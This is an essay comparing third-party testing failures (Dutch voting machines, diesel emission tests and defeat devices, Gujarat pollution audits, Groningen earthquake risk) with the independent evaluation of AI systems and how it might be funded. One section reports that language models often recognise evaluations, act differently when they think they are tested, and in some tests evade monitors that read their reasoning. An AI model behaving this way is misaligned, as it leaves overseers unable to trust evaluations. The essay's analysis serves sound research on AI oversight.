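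A laboratory can pass a machine under the existing rules and still warn the government in writing that the rules omit a serious danger. According to Hermans and van Twist, TNO had the expertise to know about radiation. Sdu and TNO told the ministry that a machine based on an ordinary computer differed from the older ones, but they talked about matters like drop tests and dripping water. When the ministry showed little interest, they did not pursue the subject. The ministry also made a warning less likely when one of its legal advisers asked TNO not to cast doubt on the validity of the rules when dealing with suppliers.

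The defence therefore clears TNO of testing dishonestly, but TNO had written much of the rules' technical content, so it is a weak excuse for the gaps in them. It is a stronger excuse for PTB, because the German ministry issued the guidelines. But PTB had given its first positive evaluation before any rules for such machines existed, when it presumably had more freedom to decide what to examine.

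In 2005 a Dutch minister told parliament that a physical recount was unnecessary because the machines were reliable. TNO's statements supported only the claim that the machines met the 1997 requirements.

### The same risk in AI checklists

A body that writes an AI checklist and then applies it runs the same risk. A system cannot fail the assessment because of a danger missing from the list, and the body has little reason to look for such dangers, since finding one would cast doubt on systems it has already passed. Fraunhofer IAIS, which wrote the AI Assessment Catalog and advises companies that use it, is partly in this position. Its catalogue improves on the Dutch rules by requiring an analysis of each application's specific risks, which allows an assessor to add a danger that the institute did not foresee. The catalogue is also public, but so were the Dutch requirements, and it took nine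 years before anyone publicly demonstrated how serious the gap in them was.

Barring those who write the list from testing would make good testers harder to find, because few people know enough about advanced AI to do either job well. The Dutch ministry turned to TNO in 1990 for much the same reason. A less drastic solution is to let other experts attack a system without keeping to the list, and to require the tester to report which dangers it did not test for. Someone other than the tester should also decide when the list needs to change. The two-year interval that Hermans and van Twist proposed would be too long for general-purpose models, which can gain new abilities within months.

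Most AI risks have no equivalent to the Dutch return to paper ballots, which voters can check themselves. Members of the public cannot check whether a model would help somebody make a weapon, so they have to rely on experts. Those experts may also find it harder to discover what an official test missed. Gonggrijp's group could borrow a voting machine and take it apart without asking Nedap. Researchers can do something similar with an open-weight model, but not with a closed one.

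## Diesel emission measurements by TNO and the EU's Joint Research Centre

TNO overlooked the main danger when it approved voting machines, but it found a serious problem with diesel cars. It has measured vehicle emissions for the Dutch government since 1987. Its tests showed that new diesel cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted several times as much on the road. TNO published such results repeatedly for years before the Volkswagen scandal of September 2015, but the cars stayed on sale.

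Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form ozone. The European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017) links breaches of the EU's air quality standards for nitrogen dioxide to about 72,000 premature deaths in 2012. The Dutch environment ministry paid for TNO's measurements, so the testers did not depend on fees from car makers. TNO mainly used the results to calculate emission factors, which are average emissions for a type of vehicle on a type of road. The government needs these factors to predict air pollution.

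### The official test and the road

To sell a new model in the EU, a manufacturer had to have a car pass a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle, which took its final form in 1997. The car first stood for at least six hours at 20 to 30°C. A driver then drove it 11 kilometres on rollers in about 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of speeds with four identical rounds of gentle town driving and one faster stretch. The rollers simulated the car's weight and the resistance of air and tyres. The laboratory collected the exhaust and divided the mass of nitrogen oxides by the distance. The limit was 180 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard of 2009 and 80 under Euro 6, which took effect in 2014.

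A fixed routine makes results comparable, but it also lets engineers tune a car for those 20 minutes and neglect everything else.

For road tests, TNO loaded the car with about 170 kilograms of analysers, batteries and a generator, and sent a technician along with the driver. It also developed a simpler set of sensors weighing about 10 kilograms. The standard trip covered 73.5 kilometres of town, country and motorway driving and took about an hour and a half. Traffic and weather differ from day to day, so results from similar trips with the heavier equipment could vary by about 30 per cent.

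That is far too little to explain the gap TNO found. The table shows five Euro 6 cars tested in 2014 and 2015, with figures from *NOx emissions of Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel passenger cars* (Kadijk, Ligterink and colleagues, 2016).

| Car | Official test, mg/km | Average on the road, mg/km | Road average compared with the limit of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW 530 | 28 | 123 | 1.5 times |
| Peugeot 308 | 106 | 339 | 4.2 times |
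| Audi Q7 | 58 | 412 | 5.2 times |
| Mercedes C220 | 34 | 622 | 7.8 times |
| Opel Zafira | 56 | 668 | 8.4 times |

The Zafira's road figure may be somewhat too high, because TNO tested it in warm weather with the air conditioning working hard. The Peugeot exceeded the limit even in the laboratory, although the report's text says that all the Euro 6 cars met it. One car over the limit does not prove that a model breaks the rules, because the law requires testing several cars before reaching that conclusion. The BMW shows that manufacturers could already build a diesel car with fairly low emissions on the road.

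Older Euro 5 cars were no better, typically emitting 400 to 1,000 milligrams per kilometre in realistic driving. The Euro 5 limit was a fifth of the Euro 1 limit, but diesel cars' emissions on the road had not fallen significantly between the two standards.

When TNO repeated the official test with a warm engine, emissions rose, although they should have fallen because exhaust-cleaning equipment works better when warm. The Audi emitted 214 milligrams per kilometre, compared with 58 in the official test. Euro 5 Volkswagen Passats, which TNO tested in November 2011, emitted 574, compared with 112. The driving pattern was the same in both tests, so neither traffic nor aggressive driving could explain the increase.

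### One Mercedes in the cold

TNO tested the Mercedes C220 in February 2015. On the official test it emitted 34 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, less than half the limit. TNO then ran it through other laboratory cycles, including one based on recordings of real traffic, and measured between 15 and 51 milligrams. On the road, it averaged 665 milligrams with the heavy equipment and 622 with the light sensors. Over the 2,885 kilometres driven with the light sensors, it emitted about 1.8 kilograms of nitrogen oxides, compared with 0.23 kilograms for a car exactly at the limit.

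These results rule out several explanations. The car was not faulty, since it did well in the laboratory. Realistic driving alone did not raise its emissions, which stayed low when it followed a realistic speed pattern on the rollers. The weight of the equipment mattered little, since the two systems gave similar results. One big remaining difference was temperature, which was 0 to 4°C on the road and at least 20°C in the laboratory.

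Mercedes told TNO that engine-protection functions were active at these low temperatures. TNO called this technically plausible but did not verify it. TNO then tested a second C220 on 12 similar trips in 2016. *Review of results of emission tests by TNO on Mercedes diesel vehicles* (Smokers, Ligterink and colleagues, 2018) reports that emissions were generally at or below the limit above 15°C, and rose about sevenfold on average as the temperature fell from 15 to 5°C. The average daytime temperature in the Netherlands is around 11°C, so the increase occurred in ordinary weather.

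In February 2018 a German newspaper reported that American investigators had found software in Mercedes cars that could reduce exhaust cleaning after 26 kilometres, or recognise a test from the pattern of speeds. The Dutch ministry asked TNO to check its old data. Smokers and colleagues found no switch at 26 kilometres in 141 trips with the second car. They also found no sign that the first car had recognised the official cycle, because its emissions were low on every laboratory cycle. The C220 could therefore pass the test and pollute heavily on the road just by responding to cold, without recognising the test.

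EU law banned "defeat devices", which it defined as parts of a car's design that sense conditions such as temperature or speed and make emission controls less effective in normal use. But it allowed exceptions, including one for protecting the engine. Agence Europe's *Industry arguments seem again to be called into question in VW scandal* (2016) reports that Richard Smokers of TNO told members of the European Parliament in May 2016 that the engine-protection argument was not technically valid. The experts whom Gieseke and Gerbrandy cite were less categorical about exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds exhaust back into the engine to lower the combustion temperature and can clog in severe cold. But they saw no good reason to turn off a catalyst in cold weather once the exhaust is hot enough.

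### "Partly switched off"

TNO had described the underlying practice by December 2013. The English summary of *Investigations and real world emission performance of Euro 6 light-duty vehicles* (Ligterink, Kadijk et al., 2013) says that control strategies are active and effective during the official test, but that in real driving "the systems can be (partly) switched off". The Dutch summary says more bluntly that the systems are partly switched off in practice "for economic reasons".

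One system for cleaning diesel exhaust injects a urea solution to help turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Kadijk, van Mensch and Spreen (2015), in *Detailed investigations and real-world emission performance of Euro 6 diesel passenger cars*, calculated that if most of the available cars used enough of the solution, their drivers would have to refill the urea tank between services. A manufacturer could have an economic reason to use less, because this would spare its customers the extra refills.

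After the Volkswagen scandal broke, a Dutch television programme drew attention to the 2013 passage. According to DutchNews.nl's *Diesel cars break emission limits in real-world tests*, a ministry spokesman replied that the ministry had not known of deliberate manipulation and had not read the report as claiming that systems had been adapted or switched off. The statement about the report is hard to accept, since the ministry had commissioned it and the Dutch summary made that claim plainly. The statement that the ministry had not known of deliberate manipulation is more reasonable, because TNO had not written that any manufacturer was breaking the law or that any car could detect a test, and had not recommended investigating particular models.

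The European Environment Agency told the parliamentary inquiry that it had responded to TNO's finding by drawing attention to high on-road emissions, in line with its mandate to provide information (EEA, 2016). Like TNO, it had no power to take a car off the market.

### Why the findings had so little effect

TNO published its results but did not name the cars. The May 2015 report identified the Mercedes only by a code. A buyer could learn that diesel cars in general polluted more than their certificates suggested, but not which ones to avoid. Another laboratory that wanted to check the most alarming result did not know which model to test.

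Manufacturers and importers saw the results for their own cars and could respond before publication. Importers also lent some of the cars for the earlier tests, manufacturers supplied settings for the rollers, and Ligterink and colleagues mention that a manufacturer was sometimes present. TNO later got most of its cars from rental companies. This is safer because a manufacturer or importer could prepare a car before lending it for a test, though there is no evidence that any did.

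The samples were also small. The 2016 report lists 28 sets of tests, 23 of which each involved only one car. TNO wrote that its programme was not intended for enforcement and could not provide legally watertight proof of fraud. Even with larger samples, high emissions on the road would not in themselves have breached the numerical limits, which applied only to the official laboratory test.

The Dutch government used TNO's high emission figures in its air quality plans, which made the plans more realistic than if they had relied on the legal limits. TNO's results also supported the case for an official road test. But both uses concerned diesel cars as a group, so they put no pressure on the maker of any one model.

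### Was TNO right to withhold the names?

TNO released the names on 9 March 2016, almost six months after the scandal broke. Kadijk and colleagues explained that TNO had withheld them with the interests of the various parties in mind and now wanted to contribute to the public debate. The ministry had also asked for more openness.

TNO's best argument was that readers would treat its figures as a ranking. It had tested the cars on different trips and in different weather, and the differences between tests could exceed the differences between cars. This worry was justified. NL Times' *Europe's cleanest diesel cars still fail strict EU emissions rules* (2016) put the Volkswagen Passat CC among the worst performers and the Audi Q7 in a less bad group. But averaged over all road trips, the Passat emitted 294 milligrams per kilometre and the Audi 412, and on the city route they were almost equal.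 The article did report TNO's warnings that the tests varied too much for clear judgements and did not prove the use of cheating software.

Discussing results with manufacturers could also prevent mistakes. TNO measured 305 milligrams for a Renault Mégane on the official test, where the limit was 180. Renault replied that 14 cars of that model had passed official checks supervised by a French testing body, and TNO accepted that its own result did not indicate that the model broke the rules. Publishing the model's name without Renault's reply would have been unfair.

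But none of this required anonymity. In 2016 TNO published the names together with the test conditions, the manufacturers' explanations and several pages of caveats, and it could have done the same in 2013 or 2015. Uncertainty of 30 per cent is a good reason not to rank two similar cars, but a poor reason to withhold the name of a car that emits nearly eight times the limit, especially when the manufacturer has already had a chance to reply. Manufacturers might have stopped cooperating if TNO named their cars, but TNO could rent cars and measure their road resistance itself.

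A fairer compromise would have been to give manufacturers a fixed period to comment and then publish. TNO should also have sent the named results for the most suspicious cars to the authorities that had approved those cars and asked for further tests. South Korea's AI Safety Institute faces a similar choice when it labels models only as A, B and C.

TNO's public reports nevertheless showed that the official test was failing. NPL's police clients were less open, and kept a finding of racial bias inside government for over a year.

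### What the Commission's own laboratory found

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the European Commission's in-house scientific service. The Commission asked it in 2005 to study emissions in real driving, and it began testing cars on the road in 2007. In November 2010 it presented anonymised results to governments and industry. Diesel cars emitted on average two to four times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and up to 14 times the limit over individual parts of a trip. The JRC also concluded that portable equipment was accurate enough to use in regulation.

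The JRC came closer than TNO to identifying a defeat device. In April 2012 its staff reported in an internal e-mail that a Euro 5 diesel car met the emission limits only between 20 and 30°C, the temperature range of the official test. For at least 20 minutes after starting, the engine's behaviour also depended on its starting temperature. An official in the Commission's industry department replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating". Two former heads in that department told the inquiry that nobody had informed them, and nothing further happened.

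A 2013 JRC report mentioned the possible use of "defeat strategies" under normal conditions. The European Commission argued in its *Follow up to the European Parliament resolution of 4 April 2017* that the JRC's reports of 2011 and 2013 had raised no specific concerns and contained no concrete evidence of defeat devices. That may describe the two reports fairly, but it does not address the e-mail, which concerned a specific car and specific temperatures.

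The JRC did not need to please manufacturers, and it was part of the Commission, which proposed the rules, but neither advantage helped much. The Commission held that searching for defeat devices was the job of national authorities, so it never asked the JRC to investigate further. It then cited the lack of any indication of defeat devices as its reason for not asking.

### Who knew what

Gieseke and Gerbrandy concluded that the Commission, national authorities and many others had known about the gap between laboratory and road emissions since at least 2004 or 2005. Those who knew generally blamed an outdated test and manufacturers' efforts to optimise cars for it. Hardly anyone suspected illegal software, even though American regulators had found defeat devices in cars in 1995 and in lorries in 1998.

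No European authority looked for such devices before September 2015, although at least Germany, France, Italy and Luxembourg had evidence that emission controls responded to conditions like those of the official test. The inquiry found that member states had broken their legal duty to enforce the ban, and it accused the Commission of maladministration for failing to follow up the warnings. After the scandal, the Dutch vehicle authority tested 30 cars and found unusual behaviour in 16.

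Reform of the test was also slow. Participants at the 2010 workshop expected a road test to be ready for adoption by the end of 2012, but it became binding for new models only in September 2017. At first it allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. Developing the test was difficult, but Gieseke and Gerbrandy also blamed the delay on pressure from industry, whose experts made up more than half of the working group, and on governments that wanted to spare car makers after the 2008 financial crisis.

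Parliament's inquiry was partly judging the consequences of Parliament's own decision, because Parliament had helped to pass the 2007 law that introduced new limits but kept the old test. Parliament had also written into that law a duty for the Commission to update the test, and the documents about the delay support the criticism of the Commission.

### How American regulators got to Volkswagen

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, knew about the European results and wanted to see whether diesel cars did better under stricter American limits. It commissioned West Virginia University to test two Volkswagens and a BMW on American roads in 2013. The Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the US limit, while the BMW generally met it. California's air regulator tested the same cars in its laboratory, where the Volkswagens passed.

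The American university's May 2014 report also left the cars unnamed, calling them A, B and C. In this case, however, a regulator had worked with the researchers and knew which cars they were. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but Californian officials retested them and found little improvement. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California then refused to approve the company's next diesel models until it explained the results. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected tests and turned on full emission controls only during them.

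The EPA told the European inquiry that it had questioned Volkswagen further partly because emissions were higher with a warm engine. TNO had seen this in the Passats in 2011, but also in other makes, so the measurement alone could not single out Volkswagen or prove that the software was illegal. The proof came when a regulator that could keep new cars off the market demanded an explanation. In Europe, car makers did not have to disclose their emission strategies until 2016, and only the national authority that had approved a model could effectively withdraw its certificate.

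### Test detection in cars and evaluation awareness in AI

Language models can also tell tests from ordinary use, though not perfectly. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models a mixture of test material and real conversations. Given one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, reported that this awareness can change results, with models taking fewer covert actions against their instructions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test.

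The problem has persisted as models have improved. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. OpenAI also found that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good behaviour in such tests is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, much as the 34 milligrams measured on the rollers was weak evidence of emissions on the road.

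TNO's warm-engine test suggests that testers can look for the problem by changing something that should make no difference, such as an obviously invented company name, and seeing whether the model behaves differently. A gap between testing and use does not by itself prove the problem exists. A model may behave worse with real users because their requests are longer and messier, just as the Mercedes emitted more because it was cold.

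Since 2017 the Commission's guidance on defeat devices has included "surprise testing", in which authorities vary the conditions unpredictably. Experts warned the inquiry that even on the road, a car might detect a test from an open boot or from the extra exhaust pressure that measuring equipment causes. AI testers have a harder job than emissions testers, who can drive a car on a real road. AI testers often have to invent the whole situation because, for example, they cannot let a model attack a real hospital to see whether it would.

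The comparison fails on intent, because people at Volkswagen wrote software to deceive regulators, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests from its training without anyone intending it. Evaluation awareness therefore does not prove that a developer cheated, and a ban modelled on the one for defeat devices would be hard to apply. Recognising a test also does not necessarily make a model behave better, since it might be more likely to comply with a dangerous request that it takes for an exercise.

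Sampling is easier with AI models than with cars. TNO could never be sure that one rented car was representative of its type, but every copy of a given version of an AI model has the same weights, so a tester needs only one, provided the settings and filters are also the same. Measuring behaviour in normal use is harder with AI. TNO could rent a car and drive it around Helmond without the manufacturer's help. An outside laboratory can open an ordinary account with an AI company, but its questions may still look like a test, and the records of real conversations belong to the company.

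Examining a system's internals may help evaluators more with AI than it did with cars. Experts told the inquiry that engine software was too complex for regulators to find defeat devices by reading it. AI models are even harder to read, but researchers can sometimes alter the relevant internal activity. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal activity linked to recognising tests, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. A laboratory would need more than black-box access to run that experiment.

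## Separating who pays from who tests

The Dutch government paid for TNO's diesel measurements, so TNO did not have the commercial ties that compromised BRE's fire tests. But comparing the two institutes cannot show how much the funding source mattered, because they tested different things under different rules. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence, because it changed how some auditors got their work and their pay while the others continued as before.

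### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state pollution board.

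Factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements even though the safeguards looked strict. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

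Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a reform. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. They randomly chose 233 for the reformed system in 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
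- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited some factories in the old system. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limits, calculated from the study's estimates.

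| | According to auditors | According to colleges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the colleges put the figure at 59 per cent. Almost three quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

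Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories in the reformed system, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average readings were 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at factories in the reformed system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the board used its powers, which gave the dirtiest factories the most to fear from an honest report. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up over 70 per cent of the board's actions when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but under 10 per cent when it was just above the limit.

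The size of this reduction is less certain than the effect on false reports. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of it, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings nearly halves the estimated reduction.

### Which part of the reform mattered?

The first three parts began together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Testing them separately would have required more factories than the sample contained. The parts also probably depend on one another, as Duflo and colleagues argue. Auditors who got higher pay without any checks could pocket the money. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

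The accuracy bonus began later than the other three parts. Reported pollution had been falling at the factories in the reformed system, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, though something else may have changed at those factories at the same time. The figures in the table were collected after the bonus began, when all four parts were in place, so an AI scheme that copied only the common pool can't be assumed to produce the same result.

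### What may not carry over to AI

The auditors' work was easy to check, because the law listed the pollutants and a college could measure the same outlet with the same kind of equipment. A second laboratory could also rerun an AI evaluation on the same version of a model, and would probably catch careless or invented results. But if both laboratories used a poor test, they would agree and both be wrong. Repeating TNO's tests of voting machines would not have revealed that somebody could replace the machines' program. A bonus for matching the second laboratory might discourage an evaluator from trying a better method.

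There is also little sign that AI evaluators invent results, which many Gujarat auditors apparently did. An AI evaluator who wants to keep a client is more likely to leave out an awkward test or word a finding gently. Checking the numbers would reveal neither, so the improvement would probably be smaller than in Gujarat.

Random assignment also needs enough testers. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at factories in the Gujarat sample. Kalkar and colleagues say the supply of AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient, whoever assigns the evaluation. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, so frequent reassignment would waste knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields where this is a concern.

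The role of the engineering colleges may transfer better. They did not do the ordinary audits of these factories, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked. A public laboratory like NPL or LNE could check private AI evaluators in the same way. It would need far fewer staff to repeat a fifth of their tests than to evaluate every model itself, but it would have to stop selling the same tests to developers.

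### From NAM to TNO in Groningen

In the Netherlands, the public institute TNO took over a whole risk assessment from a gas company. NAM, which Shell and ExxonMobil own, began extracting gas from the Groningen field in 1963. By early 2023 the extraction had caused 1,594 earthquakes, and residents had filed more than 267,000 damage claims. According to NAM's *Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment of Production Profile "GTS raming 2021"* (2021), the company had prepared ten assessments of the earthquake risk since 2012 on the minister's instructions. TNO took over in 2021, commissioned by the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate (TNO, 2021).

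The assessment estimates each building's yearly probability of collapsing in an earthquake and killing someone in or near it. The government can compare this figure with its safety standard and use it to decide which buildings to strengthen first, as TNO's *Publieke Seismische Dreigings en Risicoanalyse Groningen gasveld 2022* (2022) explains. NAM had an interest in a low figure because a high one could limit its gas production.

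*Groningers before Gas* (2023), the report of the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen, found that NAM had long held an unexamined monopoly on knowledge about the gas field. The law contributed by making NAM, as the operator, responsible for researching the effects of its own mining. NAM seldom asked outsiders to check the assumptions in its models.

After an earthquake near Assen in 1986, the geographer Meent van der Sluis blamed gas extraction, and a spokesman for the gas company NAM called this a fairy tale. NAM and the national meteorological institute accepted the connection only in 1993. Until 2012, the established view was still that earthquakes would stay small and do little damage. Large research programmes began in 2017, more than 50 years after the first extraction.

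The committee blamed others besides NAM. It described a closed circle of experts, including the mining regulator, Delft University of Technology and TNO itself, who worked together from the start, set most of the research agenda and rarely took outsiders seriously. Moving the assessment to TNO therefore did more to remove NAM's financial interest than to change the habits of thought that had led everyone to underestimate the danger.

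TNO also built on existing work. It based its software on NAM's method, although it wrote the program independently (TNO, 2020). For the first public assessment, NAM still supplied the forecasts of gas pressure and subsidence and recalibrated the model that predicts earthquakes. This made sense because NAM ran the field and had most of the data, but a mistake in NAM's forecasts could still have affected TNO's results.

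The results changed somewhat. TNO (2021) reported that the model changes it recommended generally raised the estimated risks, and that 842 buildings failed the safety standard for the coming gas year. This is consistent with NAM having been too optimistic, but it does not prove bias, because competent teams can reasonably choose different models.

Outside experts now regularly criticize TNO's work. The KEM subpanel, in *Advice on model versions for PSHRA 2023* (2023), describes itself as a group of independent international experts who review TNO's models and advise the ministry and the mining regulator every year. This outside review addresses the closed-circle problem better than the change of institute did. A laboratory that relied on a developer's logs or test results to evaluate AI would need similar critics, even if the developer paid it nothing.

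### A common fund for evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that the leading AI companies pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate that each company would pay $10 million to $50 million. Even at the low end, five companies would contribute $50 million, five times the reported budget of CAISI, NIST's AI centre. A non-profit would run the fund, select the evaluators and pay them.

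This plan has two of Gujarat's four measures, because the company neither chooses the evaluator nor pays it directly. It also gives evaluators a protected way to report interference, but it does not require anyone to repeat a set share of the tests. It would rotate evaluators who work with a single company, but Gujarat's similar three-year limit did not prevent false reports.

The plan's main weakness is that contributions are voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund. A large contributor that disliked a report could stop paying, leaving less money for every evaluator. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms, has a similar problem. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board in advance, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta for more money.

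Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make payment compulsory. They borrow from the American body that oversees company auditors, which collects legally required fees from the companies those auditors check. For AI, an administrator independent of both developers and evaluators would collect the fees and assign the work. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. A developer could object to an evaluator's qualifications or to a documented conflict of interest, but could not choose a replacement. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with no extra money for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

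This comes closer to the Gujarat reform. It includes a reserve for repeating tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block, and an oversight body would review a random selection of finished evaluations. The biggest difference is that a committee would choose among the bids. That should produce better-qualified evaluators than a lottery, but companies and politicians could lobby the committee. A lottery among all qualified bidders would reduce this risk.

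The Gujarat experiment does not show whether a pool funded by company fees would keep evaluators independent, because Duflo and colleagues raised the money for their pool themselves and the factories paid nothing into it. An evaluator paid from company fees might still worry that a harsh report would lead the industry to campaign for lower fees. That pressure should be weaker than the fear of losing a particular client, but the experiment did not measure it.

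### Licensed verification organisations

Several American states and members of Congress want to license evaluators as "independent verification organisations", expert bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Connecticut is running a voluntary pilot with up to five such organisations. A company that passes can use the result as evidence to defend itself in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to take part, but also makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to them.

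Two federal proposals from the middle of 2026 go further. A discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license organisations that audit frontier models twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to be assessed every six months. Both concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as AI helping with weapons. Kalkar and colleagues object that this focus neglects more common harms in places like schools and recruitment. Testing AI in a particular use is also closer to what Fraunhofer, LNE and TNO already do.

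The Gujarat auditors were licensed, and the board could revoke their licences, but they still falsely reported more than a quarter of readings as within the limits. Licensing can keep out incompetent testers, but it does little to stop competent ones from misreporting to please a client. The Illinois audit law also requires auditors to be financially independent of the companies. How much this helps will depend on whether it stops developers from choosing and paying their own auditors.

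Kalkar and colleagues would bar licensed evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. Under that rule, LNE could not help a company choose its performance measures and then evaluate its product. They also suggest slipping cases with known answers into evaluators' ordinary work, to check whether evaluators are as careful there as in an examination.

A licence does not give the evaluator access either. Under their plan, the evaluator would state in advance what information it needs, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. If the developer still withheld something important, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer would gain less by refusing. The full report would go to the developer and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court where necessary. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the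 overall result and its limitations.

All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they could benefit from a law that requires more independent evaluation. They still propose demanding requirements for evaluators and acknowledge that most of the necessary bodies do not exist yet.

Supporters disagree about how soon the system could work. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that organisations such as METR, and cybersecurity and audit firms, already have much of the expertise and that only a requirement to use them is missing. Kalkar and colleagues want to phase in the requirements because there are too few evaluators and reliable methods. Their caution seems justified, at least for the most advanced models, because METR found some of the evidence it saw at Anthropic inadequate, a problem that more auditors would not have fixed.

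### Public laboratories

Instead of collecting fees, a government could give a laboratory like NIST or NPL enough base funding to evaluate AI without paying clients. There is an economic argument for this. Test questions wear out as models improve or learn the answers, and only scarce experts can write good new ones. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, represent a model's test score as

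*s = q + ξ + ε/B*

Here *q* is the model's true quality, *B* is the validity of the test, *ε* is random error with variance *σ²*, and *ξ* is systematic bias, which can arise, for example, when the developer trains the model on the test. The variance of the random part is *σ²/B²*. If validity halves, this variance quadruples, so the same gap between two models' scores is much weaker evidence of a difference in quality.

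A company that maintains a test captures only part of its value, since regulators, buyers and researchers can use the published scores without paying. If the company captures a quarter, it will stop improving the test once another dollar of spending brings less than four dollars of benefit to society, even though further spending would still be worthwhile. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend steady public or semi-public funding, with secret questions and open procedures. In their equation, better validity reduces the random error but not the systematic bias *ξ*, so a public laboratory could spend generously on a test and still mislead people if developers had seen the questions.

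NIST has begun to offer something of this kind. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme, launched in August, that tests models on data their developers have not seen, which should help to prevent cheating. The programme starts with image analysis in three fields, including quantum science, and governments cannot yet use it to find out whether a model could help someone attack a computer network.

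Public funding does not guarantee useful results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares what OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about outside testing of several recent models. The companies listed multiple weaknesses found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not publish, perhaps because they were classified. Both bodies are publicly funded, so the gap probably also reflects differences in budget, staff and stability.

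*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a new laboratory for the Commerce Department. It would be a federally funded research centre, subject to the usual limits on outside commercial interests, and could recruit more competitively than an ordinary agency. Its proposed tasks include evaluating models and developing standards that keep American companies in the lead. The second task would give it a reason to evaluate those companies' models leniently even if they paid it nothing.

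### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The testing must include attempts to make the model misbehave, but developers can do it internally. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

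The code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign it to show that they comply with the Act must also have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks before release. The two main exceptions are for a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed, and for a developer that searched early but could not find a suitable evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help create more.

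The developer still appoints the evaluator under the code. This is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, although the Commission can question the developer's choice. A common fund could fix this by assigning evaluators itself, if the Commission accepted them.

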